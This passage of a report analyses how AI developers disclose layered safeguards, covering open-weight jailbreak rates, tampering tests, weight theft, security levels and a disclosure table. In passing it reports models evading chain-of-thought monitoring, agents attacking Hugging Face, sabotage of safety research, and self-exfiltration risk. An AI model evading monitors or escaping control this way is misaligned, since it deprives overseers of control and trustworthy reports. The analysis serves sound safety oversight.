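| Configuration | Unsafe, direct questions | Refused, direct questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Refused, with jailbreaks |
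|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 weights alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 weights alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |

When run from its released weights, R1 gave unsafe answers to a quarter of the direct questions and 86% of the jailbreaks, so an attacker would hardly need to retrain it. DeepSeek's hosted service gave unsafe answers to only 4.3% of the jailbreaks. Someone who tried jailbreaks only on DeepSeek's website would therefore greatly underestimate how often the released model gives unsafe answers to them.

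Risk control missed about a third of R1's unsafe answers to direct questions (8.5 / 25.2) but only 5% of those to jailbreaks (4.3 / 85.9). The keyword list may explain the difference. A direct question without a listed word never reaches the second model, while a long jailbreak instruction is more likely to contain one. DeepSeek had also instructed the second model to watch for manipulation. More carefully disguised attacks might succeed more often against the service.

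The claim in DeepSeek's summary of the results that R1 handles questions about illegal and criminal behaviour exceptionally well is accurate only when risk control is on. In that configuration, R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions, its lowest rate for any of the four subjects. Without risk control, the rate was 28.9%, its second highest.

DeepSeek's comparison on six public benchmarks is also easy to misread. R1's average safety score is listed as 95.0%, with the bare model's 85.9% in brackets. DeepSeek gives a separate bare score for only one of the six, HarmBench, where R1 drops from 89.3% to 35.0%. The bare average reuses the other five scores unchanged. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, so the drop is mainly a copyright concern. The 1,120-question test is a better guide to the safety of the released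 weights.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. DeepSeek tested other companies' closed models with whatever safeguards their makers had added, so the fair comparison is with R1 with risk control. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini, and suggests that o3-mini's separate policy-violation check may have played an important part. This result is useful to someone choosing between the two as tested, but it can't show how much safer o3-mini's weights are.

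R1 seems to have had little safety training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 answered a substantial portion of unsafe prompts harmfully, which it calls unsurprising given the model's limited safety training. DeepSeek's figures for the model without its risk control system also suggest this. To its credit, the company warns that people who run R1 locally don't have this system, and it advises anyone offering R1 as a service to add a similar one.

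### What developers disclose

Most open-weight developers publish much less than this about their models' safety. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, from companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They looked for five safety practices that matter especially for open-weight models.

| Practice | Families whose documentation mentioned it |
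|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Widening access in stages before release | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 of 10 |

The researchers point out that a developer may have done some of these things without reporting them. Even 6 out of 10 is a high count, since three of those developers wrote no more than a paragraph, and Alibaba and Google wrote between one and three sentences. Some described the data used for safety fine-tuning, which an attacker can undo, rather than the filtering of pre-training data.

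Open models have become much more capable since then. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) claims the best results of any open model on cybersecurity tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights can use the skills behind that score, so a high score is a reason to look for a tampering test, but it can't replace one. The comparisons of search and Chinese writing in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) can't replace one either, because they measure how useful the model is.

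*Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports that the K3 model still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beats the other models the company tested. Classifiers restrict access to some of Fable 5's skills, as its cyber results show. Someone who downloads K3's weights faces no such barrier unless Moonshot built it into the weights, so two models with similar general scores can pose quite different risks.

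Moonshot first offered K3 through its own apps and API and promised to release the weights by 27 July 2026. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) confirms that the weights and a technical report followed. A hosted period lets a developer watch for misuse while it can still change its plans. Moonshot said it waited in order to help other companies run the model reliably. A reader would need to know whether anyone also looked for safety problems during that time, and whether a bad finding could have stopped the release.

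### Distillation passes on skill without the safeguards

Capability can also spread without anyone copying the weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers generated by another, the teacher. DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on them. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

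Models distilled from R1 do not include DeepSeek's risk control system. Their refusals depend on their own earlier training and on the examples they learned from, so neither set of R1 safety results applies to them, and each one needs its own tests. The developer of a closed model can use classifiers to keep some answers out of a distilled model's training data, but it has no control over the distilled model afterwards.

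### A checklist for judging a release

1. **List every file the developer published.** Some developers also release a base model, from before post-training, which has had no refusal training at all. A distilled or compressed version counts as a separate model.

2. **Cross out everything that needs a host.** Classifiers, monitors, account bans and the developer's system prompt all go. A companion classifier counts only for hosts that install it.

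3. **Find the refusal results for the weights alone, including under jailbreaks.** Use them to estimate what happens when people run the model unmodified. If the developer gives one score without a configuration, and also runs the model as a service, the score may describe the service.

4. **Look for capability results after tampering.** Check which dangers the test covered, how much money and skill the imagined attacker had, and whether anyone outside the company took part. A test that only removed refusals is useful but weaker than one that also tried to add skill.

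5. **Ask what the developer left out of the training data.** The claim needs an amount and a test of what the model doesn't know. It also needs a test with the missing knowledge supplied in the prompt, or with search tools.

6. **Be sceptical of "tamper-resistant".** Look for attacks by independent researchers, using more than one method, and for the number of training steps the safeguard survived. Ordinary fine-tuning should be among the tests.

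7. **Compare the tampered model with a fixed danger threshold as well as with rival open models.** A small increase over the last release can still cross the threshold.

8. **Check what happened before the weights went out.** A period of limited access is worth something if the developer was looking for misuse and was prepared to cancel.

9. **If there is no tampering test, assume that a determined downloader can use everything the model knows.** The best estimate of that is the highest capability score anyone has obtained from the model, with refusals removed or counted as correct. Even that may be too low, because the downloader can keep training.

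## Judging a model whose weights may be stolen

Someone who steals a closed model gets much the same thing as someone who downloads an open one. OpenAI knew that other people would run and retrain gpt-oss, and tested it accordingly. But a company that only hosts its model decides whether to release it assuming that its deployment-time safeguards will be in place. A stolen copy comes without those safeguards.

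A thief who can break into a leading AI company can presumably also retrain the stolen model. The helpful-only result is therefore a better guide than the refusal rate to what a thief could do, though it may still be an underestimate. The most important protections are those that keep the weights from leaving the company.

The most capable model a thief could steal may be an unreleased one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic uses heavily for its own coding, agentic work and data generation. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Keeping a model in-house prevents the public from misusing it, but someone could still steal the weights. The same is true of helpful-only versions, which a thief could use without first having to remove refusals.

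### What a thief would get from Mythos 5

Anthropic discusses theft in the Mythos 5 card under CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 does not cross the threshold but is close to it, and said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

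Most of the tests with human experts used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic did not compare this version directly with the final Mythos 5 but expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. In one trial, five teams of three worked out catastrophic biological scenarios on paper. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and someone skilled at using language models. The teams said the model gave them moderate to high help at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

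Anthropic's strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2 capability came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, run on the final model. Six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one. Expert graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

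Anthropic put Mythos 5 below the threshold mainly because it rarely came up with genuinely new approaches and tended to carry on with a user's plan even after noticing flaws in it. The company also pointed out that getting the best science out of a model takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and repeated attempts. These requirements are reassuring about most customers but much less so about a state, which can supply the scientists and keep trying for as long as it likes. Anthropic also expects better prompting and tools to fix some of the model's failings, such as inventing citations and losing track of requirements in long sessions.

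Nobody checked in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. The results, good and bad, are about the quality of plans.

### Why Anthropic still calls the risk low

Anthropic writes that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. In the same passage, it concludes that the catastrophic risk from novel weapons is low, though higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

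Both statements can be true, because the "significant chance" applies only if a state makes the attempt:

*probability of theft = probability of a determined attempt × probability that the attempt succeeds*

Anthropic calls the risk low mainly because it does not currently believe that such states are prioritising an attempt to steal the weights. Outsiders can't check this, and a government could change its priorities faster than a company could rebuild its security. The low rating therefore depends heavily on those states' priorities, which Anthropic doesn't control.

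Anthropic also argues that the risk of such access is no higher than for other models on the market. This compares only the chance of access and leaves out the harm that would follow. If Mythos 5 is better at biology than those models, an equal chance of theft means more expected harm. Anthropic adds that it is actively developing its protections against this threat, which may help later but does little to protect the weights it holds now.

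Anthropic promised a fuller discussion in its next Risk Report, which it published on 14 August 2026. The overall judgment seems unchanged. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the document on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic still rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, but raised its rating for misaligned behaviour by the models themselves from very low to low. Neither this account nor thezvi's mentions a revised chance of theft. In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

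The August report does put rough odds on the steps towards a catastrophe with a novel weapon. As thezvi relays them, they are:

- a 1% to 10% chance that a given threat actor tries to develop one
- a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds
- a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident

Multiplying these gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per actor per decade. The overall estimates thezvi quotes, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times higher, which would fit about ten such actors.

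A stolen model would matter mostly by raising the chance that an attempt succeeds. If it raised one state's chance from 5% to 10%, the risk from that state would double. thezvi thinks several of the odds are too low, partly because Anthropic considers it likely that somebody is already making an attempt, and argues that even a 2% risk per decade would be extremely important to contain.

### The attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop

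Anthropic protects Mythos 5's weights under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. According to ai.rud.is, the company designed this protection to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can chain together previously unknown software flaws. ASL-3 is therefore not designed to stop the attacker in the Mythos 5 passage, a determined state.

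Anthropic lists ten security controls. The table arranges them by the part of a theft they would obstruct.

| What a thief would need to do | Controls in the way |
|---|---|
| Pose as someone with access | Hardware security keys; authorised devices only; hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts |
| Reach the weights | Approval by two people; separated networks; rejection of privileged operations from unapproved locations |
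| Run other software on the company's machines | A list of approved programs, with everything else blocked |
| Copy the file out | Limits on outgoing bandwidth; restrictions on cloud storage locations |
| Avoid notice | Central monitoring that looks for unusual activity |

The bandwidth limit relies on the large size of the weights file. Suppose, for illustration, that the file is 2 terabytes and the limit allows 10 megabytes a second. Copying the whole file would take a thief about 56 hours, which gives the monitoring team a fair chance to notice. But a thief might send the file more slowly, or find a route that the limit doesn't cover.

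Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not identify which six. This is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but it means outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work.

### How far this is from stopping a state

RAND, a US research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024. The scale is still useful because it defines each level by the attackers a company should be able to stop.

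| RAND level | Attackers the company can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

ASL-3 is closest to RAND's level 3, judging by the attackers it is meant to stop. The match isn't exact, because RAND includes insiders at that level and Anthropic excludes sophisticated ones. A determined state belongs at level 4 or 5. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic believes no frontier AI developer, itself included, currently has good enough security to stop the attackers ASL-3 excludes. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' defences, so its claim about the industry is partly a guess, but it has little reason to understate its own security.

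Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter than its current practice. According to thezvi, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a standard under which theft of weights should not significantly increase catastrophic risk, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic is also funding "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and announced in April 2026 that these projects had begun. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company describes its goals in this area as ambitions, not hard commitments. The research shouldn't count as protection until it produces a control that Anthropic uses.

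### Astra's security controls

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI encrypts checkpoints, restricts access to them more tightly than before, and isolates the systems on which it develops the model. Encryption makes a copied file useless to anyone without the key. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run them, so the protection also depends on who can access the keys and the machines that decrypt the weights.

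OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and again when it realised that Astra might reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says its safeguards at that level must cover two dangers: malicious people using the model, and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. It does not list theft of the weights as a separate danger.

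Some controls help prevent both a model's escape and the theft of its weights. A network that stops an agent from reaching the internet also makes it harder for an intruder to send out the weights. Anthropic's August report covers the possibility that a model might copy itself out of the company, and thezvi is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably prevent this in future. Still, a company can contain its own agents fairly well and be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI's account of Astra's internal deployment names no class of attacker, so readers can't use it to place the model on RAND's scale.

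### Calculating the two risks separately

The danger from a hosted model has two parts, which need different protections:

*total risk = service risk + theft risk*

*service risk = harm from misuse without deployment-time safeguards × share of that harm the safeguards miss*

*theft risk = probability of theft × harm from the bare model*

The numbers in this example are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary. Suppose that misuse of a hosted model would cause 100 units of harm a year if the model's training were the only safeguard, and that deployment-time safeguards prevent 90% of that harm. Suppose also that the chance of a determined theft attempt is 4% a year and that half of such attempts succeed, so the chance of theft is 2% a year. A stolen copy would cause 500 units of harm, because the thief can retrain it and nobody can ban the thief.

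| Situation | Service risk | Theft risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Safeguards miss 1% instead of 10% | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Theft is half as likely | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Both improvements | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The developer never releases the model | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Making the safeguards ten times better cuts the total by less than half. Even perfect classifiers would leave 10 units.

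Better safeguards might increase the theft risk. ai.rud.is reports Anthropic's concern that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company closes other ways of getting at the model's abilities. If stronger classifiers doubled the chance of an attempt to 8%, the theft risk in the example would rise to 20 and the total to 21, slightly worse than at the start. Classifiers are still worth strengthening, but a developer that does so may need to improve its security at the same time. Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent because it is adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and because attackers are getting help from better AI models faster than defences are improving.

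Among changes to the weights, refusal training lowers mainly the service risk, while leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data should lower both.

Two recent failures at Anthropic belong under service risk, even though people got around the usual safeguards. In one, in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used it to access Mythos Preview, an earlier model, for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, nobody reached the weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out. It could not have contained the problem if the weights had been stolen.

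The other failure was much larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards. The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged. The company could still search the conversations it had kept, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse. The safeguards' miss rate was effectively 100% for one group of users, however well the classifiers worked for everyone else.

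Developers also know far more about service risk than about theft risk. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, which the company could study because they involved its own service. If a thief ran a stolen copy privately, Anthropic would see none of the conversations, so a lack of known cases is weaker evidence of low risk for theft than for the service.

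### Would a thief be able to use the model?

One reply is that very few organisations could steal a frontier model, and few could run it afterwards. This is a good argument when applied to known weapons, where Anthropic worries about people with only basic technical training, who are very unlikely to break into its servers. Well-resourced groups could break in, but Anthropic assumes that they can already make such weapons without AI. Service risk should therefore be the main risk for known weapons, and better classifiers are a sensible priority.

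The reply is much weaker for novel weapons. The states most able to steal the weights also have the laboratories and experts to use them, and Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could materially improve an expert team's chances. Running the model would take expensive hardware, but a few dozen scientists need far less of it than a service with millions of customers. A thief could also use distillation to train a smaller model that runs on cheaper machines, as DeepSeek did with R1.

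Another reply is that theft adds little harm if people can already download an equally capable model. A blogger at ai.rud.is considers the open-weight model GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, but was discussing cybersecurity rather than biology and gave no test to support the claim. A fair comparison would test helpful-only or retrained versions of both models on the same biological tasks.

The small number of organisations able to steal a model limits the danger only while the thief keeps the weights private. A thief could sell or publish them, and anyone who obtained them could then run the model on suitable hardware. The model would effectively be open-weight, though the developer had never planned to release it that way and perhaps had never tested how it behaves after tampering.

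## Writing or demanding a disclosure that keeps the layers apart

Developers could answer many of a reader's questions about a model by reporting results for each layer separately. But they have good reasons for describing their safeguards together, and anyone who asks for more detail should expect to hear those reasons.

### The case for a combined account

Customers use the whole system. A family choosing a chatbot wants to know how it responds to a teenager who mentions self-harm, and has little reason to care whether the response comes from training or a system prompt. Fable 5 scores much lower on self-harm without the claude.ai prompt, and that score would mislead the family because they would be using the model with the prompt.

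Layers also affect one another. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI's misalignment monitor reads the chain of thought, so a change in the weights can weaken this deployment-time safeguard even if the monitor itself stays the same. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so the effect in normal use may be small, but separate scores for the model and the monitor could fail to show it.

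A company deciding whether to release a model also has to judge the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with every mitigation in place. A weak layer may be acceptable if the others make up for it.

Detailed disclosure could also help attackers. OpenAI calls its account of Astra's safeguards "a public summary of our internal Safeguards Report" and says the full report contains details that attackers might find useful. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership relied on the internal report when they approved the launch, so they had more information than any outside reader of the card.

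OpenAI's red-teaming suggests this concern is justified. Many of the testers could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, and OpenAI says this access made jailbreaks easier to find. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations.

### Why separate results are still useful

The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers test safeguards individually and together. Individual tests show which component is weak, often early enough to fix it. Combined tests show how the system behaves in realistic conditions and can reveal problems between components that each work alone.

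Estimating residual risk takes both kinds of test. The Forum describes comparing the protected system with an unprotected one in a model, then varying the model's inputs to see which matter most. A developer can't do this with one combined score, so if it claims to know the residual risk, it should already have some results for individual layers, even if it doesn't publish them.

The argument that disclosure helps attackers is strong for some details and weak for others. OpenAI's testers benefited from seeing the policies and the model's reasoning. Knowing that a monitor catches 90% of a model's harmful answers might show an attacker which layer to attack first, but it gives little help in producing the 10% the monitor misses. OpenAI already publishes Astra's refusal rates under jailbreaks and names a developer interface that has no misalignment monitoring. Those disclosures seem at least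 as useful to an attacker as the percentage would be.

A developer can also share sensitive results privately. OpenAI gave selected outside experts the detailed biological threat scenarios that it withheld from the public. It could share the results for each layer the same way, and ideally let the experts publish their conclusions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that a developer can separate the layers in its reasoning as well as in its tables. The argument about misaligned behaviour makes claims first about the models' hidden abilities and tendencies, then about whether mitigations would prevent a catastrophe. An appendix separates monitoring that runs alongside or after the model's work from measures that can block an action, such as sandboxing. A reader who doubts the monitoring can see which claims depend on it. Anthropic redacted parts of the report but included a section on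 the scope of the redactions.

### What Simula found in the Fable 5 card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses the quality of the reporting and does not test the models.

Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing systems, large computing budgets or configurations that the public API doesn't offer. Labelling the configuration therefore solves only part of the problem, because a reader who knows exactly what Anthropic tested may still be unable to repeat the test. Simula found similar practices at other companies. It also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about comparisons with other models and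 about contamination (test questions ending up in a model's training data).

Its main criticism was that Anthropic reported safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". In tests by the UK's AISI, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Protection against prompt injection had weakened, and the model handled self-harm less well. Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

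The criticism is partly fair. In its summary, Anthropic writes that the new models generally perform like their predecessors in these areas, and that changes to the claude.ai prompt largely dealt with the self-harm regressions. This is reasonable for claude.ai users but not for a company building its own product on the API. Anthropic could have served both by reporting on separate lines that the model had got worse and that claude.ai had improved.

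Simula's summary also combines layers. It attributes the weaker protection against prompt injection to the "model and safeguards" together, which doesn't help a reader work out what a copy of the weights would do. The sevenfold increase is hard to interpret without the original rate, because seven times a very low rate can still be low.

Simula also objected to the hidden safeguards that Anthropic briefly used in Fable 5. A disclosure should therefore state whether users can tell that a safeguard has intervened.

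Outside testers had trouble even with Fable 5's visible safeguards. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded a switch to Claude Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had completed each task. They also had to choose between a "pure" test of Fable 5 and a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. Either choice is defensible, but a ranking that mixes the two compares models on their own with products that include safeguards.

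*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) separates refusals from wrong answers. GPT-5 had higher raw scores than Fable 5 on older text benchmarks, but Fable 5 was more accurate on the questions it answered. The study concludes that the Claude releases differed in willingness to answer, not in underlying capability.

Both parts of that conclusion are doubtful. Fable 5 scored 80.2% on a medical test with images, while two earlier Claude models scored 62.3% and 55.0%, so its capability seems to have improved too. "Willingness" suggests that the model itself declined, but Anthropic deliberately routes most biology requests away from Fable 5, so classifiers may well account for many of the refusals. The study would be more useful to someone evaluating the weights if it also separated the model's own refusals from classifier blocks.

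### What the rules require

None of the main rules or official guidance appears to require a published result for each layer.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Under "safety mitigations", it lists filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, fine-tuning a model to refuse requests, and giving people access in stages. A separate security commitment covers unauthorised release, access and theft, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*. The Code therefore separates weight protection from other safeguards more clearly than Anthropic's CB-1 list does, but it puts refusal training and classifiers in one category.

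Companies that sign the Code must give the EU's AI Office a report before they put a model on the market. The law firm BCLP's guide, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that the report covers how the company identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks. The Code also recognises the importance of continuously assessing whether mitigations work. The AI Office could ask about individual layers on that basis, but the public may see only a summary of the answers.

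METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drafted *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a policy that a developer could adapt to follow the Code. The imaginary developer in the draft repeats its full risk assessment after any material change to the model's configuration and gives outside evaluators versions with minimal safety mitigations. Evaluators who tested such a version alongside the released one could measure how much the mitigations contribute, but they would need more versions to separate the effect of refusal training from that of classifiers. METR does not claim that its draft would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

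California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also requires large developers to publish their methods for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, publish the results of their assessments, and report major incidents (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025). The catastrophic risks include weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, so a chatbot's handling of self-harm would normally fall outside them. A developer could probably comply by reporting one result for the whole system.

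The law also leaves a gap for internal models. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, and the state keeps these summaries confidential. The public therefore has no right to see this information about an unreleased model, even though someone could steal its weights.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) lets developers redact published documents for reasons such as public safety or trade secrets, but requires them to describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why. A developer that won't publish a monitor's catch rate could similarly say that it has measured the rate and is withholding it, so that readers know the figure exists.

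New York's RAISE Act takes a broadly similar approach to California's and does not seem to go further in separating the layers. In its voluntary guidance on safeguards against misuse, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to set out what their safeguards need to achieve, collect evidence that they are sufficient and plan to reassess them after release. Separate results for each layer would strengthen that evidence, but a developer could also rely on tests of the whole system.

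### A disclosure table for Astra's biology safeguards

A developer could fill in the table below, or a customer could send it to the developer with the last four columns empty. The entries come from the Astra card. "Blank" means OpenAI doesn't give the information in its account of Astra's training data or safeguards. Security controls would go in a separate table because the EU Code covers them in a separate commitment.

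| Layer | Where it acts | Products covered | Configuration tested | Result | Survives release or theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of biology training data | Weights | Blank | Blank | Blank | Yes, if OpenAI did any |
| Refusal training | Weights | All products that run Astra | Model alone | Safe on severe requests: 0.998; safe on dual-use requests: 0.970; benign requests not over-refused: 0.978 | Yes, but resistance to retraining is blank |
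| Stricter refusal boundary | Weights, probably with an outside switch | High-risk scenarios; products blank | Stricter boundary on; test prompts blank | 0.977 | The training does, but the switch probably doesn't |
| Activation classifiers | Around the model | Higher-risk uses, which OpenAI doesn't list | Blank | Blank | No |
| Two-tier misuse monitor | Around the model | All conversations | Both tiers, on prepared conversations | Reported for both tiers together; catch rate on Astra's own harmful answers blank | No |
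| Account enforcement | Account systems | Varies by product; details blank | Blank | Blank | No |
| Trusted access for biology | Account systems | Vetted life-science organisations | Blank | Blank | No |
| Several layers together | Weights and host | Blank | SecureBio's safeguarded configuration; active layers blank | Refused 82.9% of requests marked for refusal; allowed 95.3% of benign ones | Only the trained part |

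A blank doesn't mean OpenAI did nothing. The card mentions filtering Astra's training data to reduce personal information, but doesn't mention removing biology content in that passage. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the data for gpt-oss, so it may well have done the same for Astra. Someone judging a stolen copy would especially want to know whether it did, because data filtering is the safeguard most likely to withstand retraining.

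Some gaps would take only a sentence to fill. OpenAI gives the stricter boundary a score of 0.977 but doesn't say which prompts it used. That looks slightly worse than the standard boundary's 0.998 on severe requests, which would be odd for a stricter setting, so OpenAI probably used different prompts or a broader definition of unsafe. OpenAI or SecureBio could also list the layers that were active in the safeguarded test.

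Filling other gaps would require new tests. OpenAI published cybersecurity completion rates for both standard access and Daybreak Blue, but it gave no such comparison for the biology programme, so readers can't tell how much more help a vetted laboratory gets.

The most useful missing number is the share of Astra's own harmful answers that the monitor catches. OpenAI may already have some of the data, because its outside red-teamers used an interface that showed which stage had blocked a request. But counting blocks by stage can make later layers look unimportant. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests, the model declines 950 and the monitor blocks 40 of the other 50. The monitor has blocked only 4% of all requests but 80% of the harmful answers that reached it. A developer should publish both figures.

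A test of the monitor on a helpful-only model's answers would need its own line in the table. Every version of the table needs a date and the model's exact name.

A shared table won't make companies' results comparable if the companies define those results differently. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audits what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about monitoring a model's written reasoning. All three now report something about "uplift", which is roughly how much better a monitor works when it can read that reasoning. OpenAI was the first to include it in a standard model release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic defines and measures uplift and related concepts differently, so readers can't compare its scores directly with OpenAI's. Developers should state next to each result what counted as a success and what the test compared.

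### What a card reveals about training methods

Even a complete table would show only how well refusal training worked, without explaining how the developer did it. "Trained to refuse" can describe several methods, and the Frontier Model Forum says that developers typically combine them:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate written examples, including refusals.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback** rewards answers that people prefer, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.
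- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback** uses another AI system to judge answers against written principles. Anthropic's constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment belong to this group.

A refusal rate can't identify the training method, because a model trained by any of these methods might give the same refusal. Cards often add little information about the method. *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. thezvi found no meaningful differences between the training section of the Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 card and those in earlier cards, though the models had changed.

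For Astra, OpenAI writes that reasoning helps its models follow the guidelines and policies it has set. This fits deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. But OpenAI doesn't name the method in that passage, and the description could also fit other methods.

"Safe completions" is a more promising clue, because OpenAI published a training method under that name with GPT-5. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it trains its models to "refuse or safely complete" some dual-use requests, so it probably still uses some form of the method. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI has kept the same training data, rewards or balance between safety and helpfulness.

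"Safe completion" is also the name of a measurement. Astra's safe completion rate is the share of its responses and actions that do not violate OpenAI's policies. A model that refused every harmful request would score perfectly, even if OpenAI had never trained it with the published safe-completion method. OpenAI measures excessive refusals separately. Astra improved on both measures, which is consistent with safe-completion training but does not prove that OpenAI used it.

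OpenAI is vaguer about the "new robustness safety training techniques" in the card's overview, though later passages offer some clues. OpenAI used adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks designed to make it fail. For prompt injection, it calls the approach GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also used to generate jailbreaks. OpenAI kept one attacking model out of Astra's training to use for testing, which implies that Astra trained on jailbreaks from at least one other.

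None of this identifies the new techniques. OpenAI had already used GPT-Red with GPT-5.6, so they could involve different attacks, a different way of rewarding the model or much more training. A reader also cannot tell whether OpenAI adopted an idea from another laboratory's published work. Anyone claiming that a particular piece of safety research made Astra safer would need confirmation from OpenAI.

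They would also need a better comparison than the one in the card. OpenAI says it believes that Astra's high refusal rates reflect its robustness training, which is plausible given how much the rates improved. But Astra also differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in its pre-training data and in how OpenAI graded its behaviour during training. To measure what the new techniques contributed, OpenAI could train two copies from the same checkpoint, use the techniques on only one, and attack both without deployment-time safeguards.
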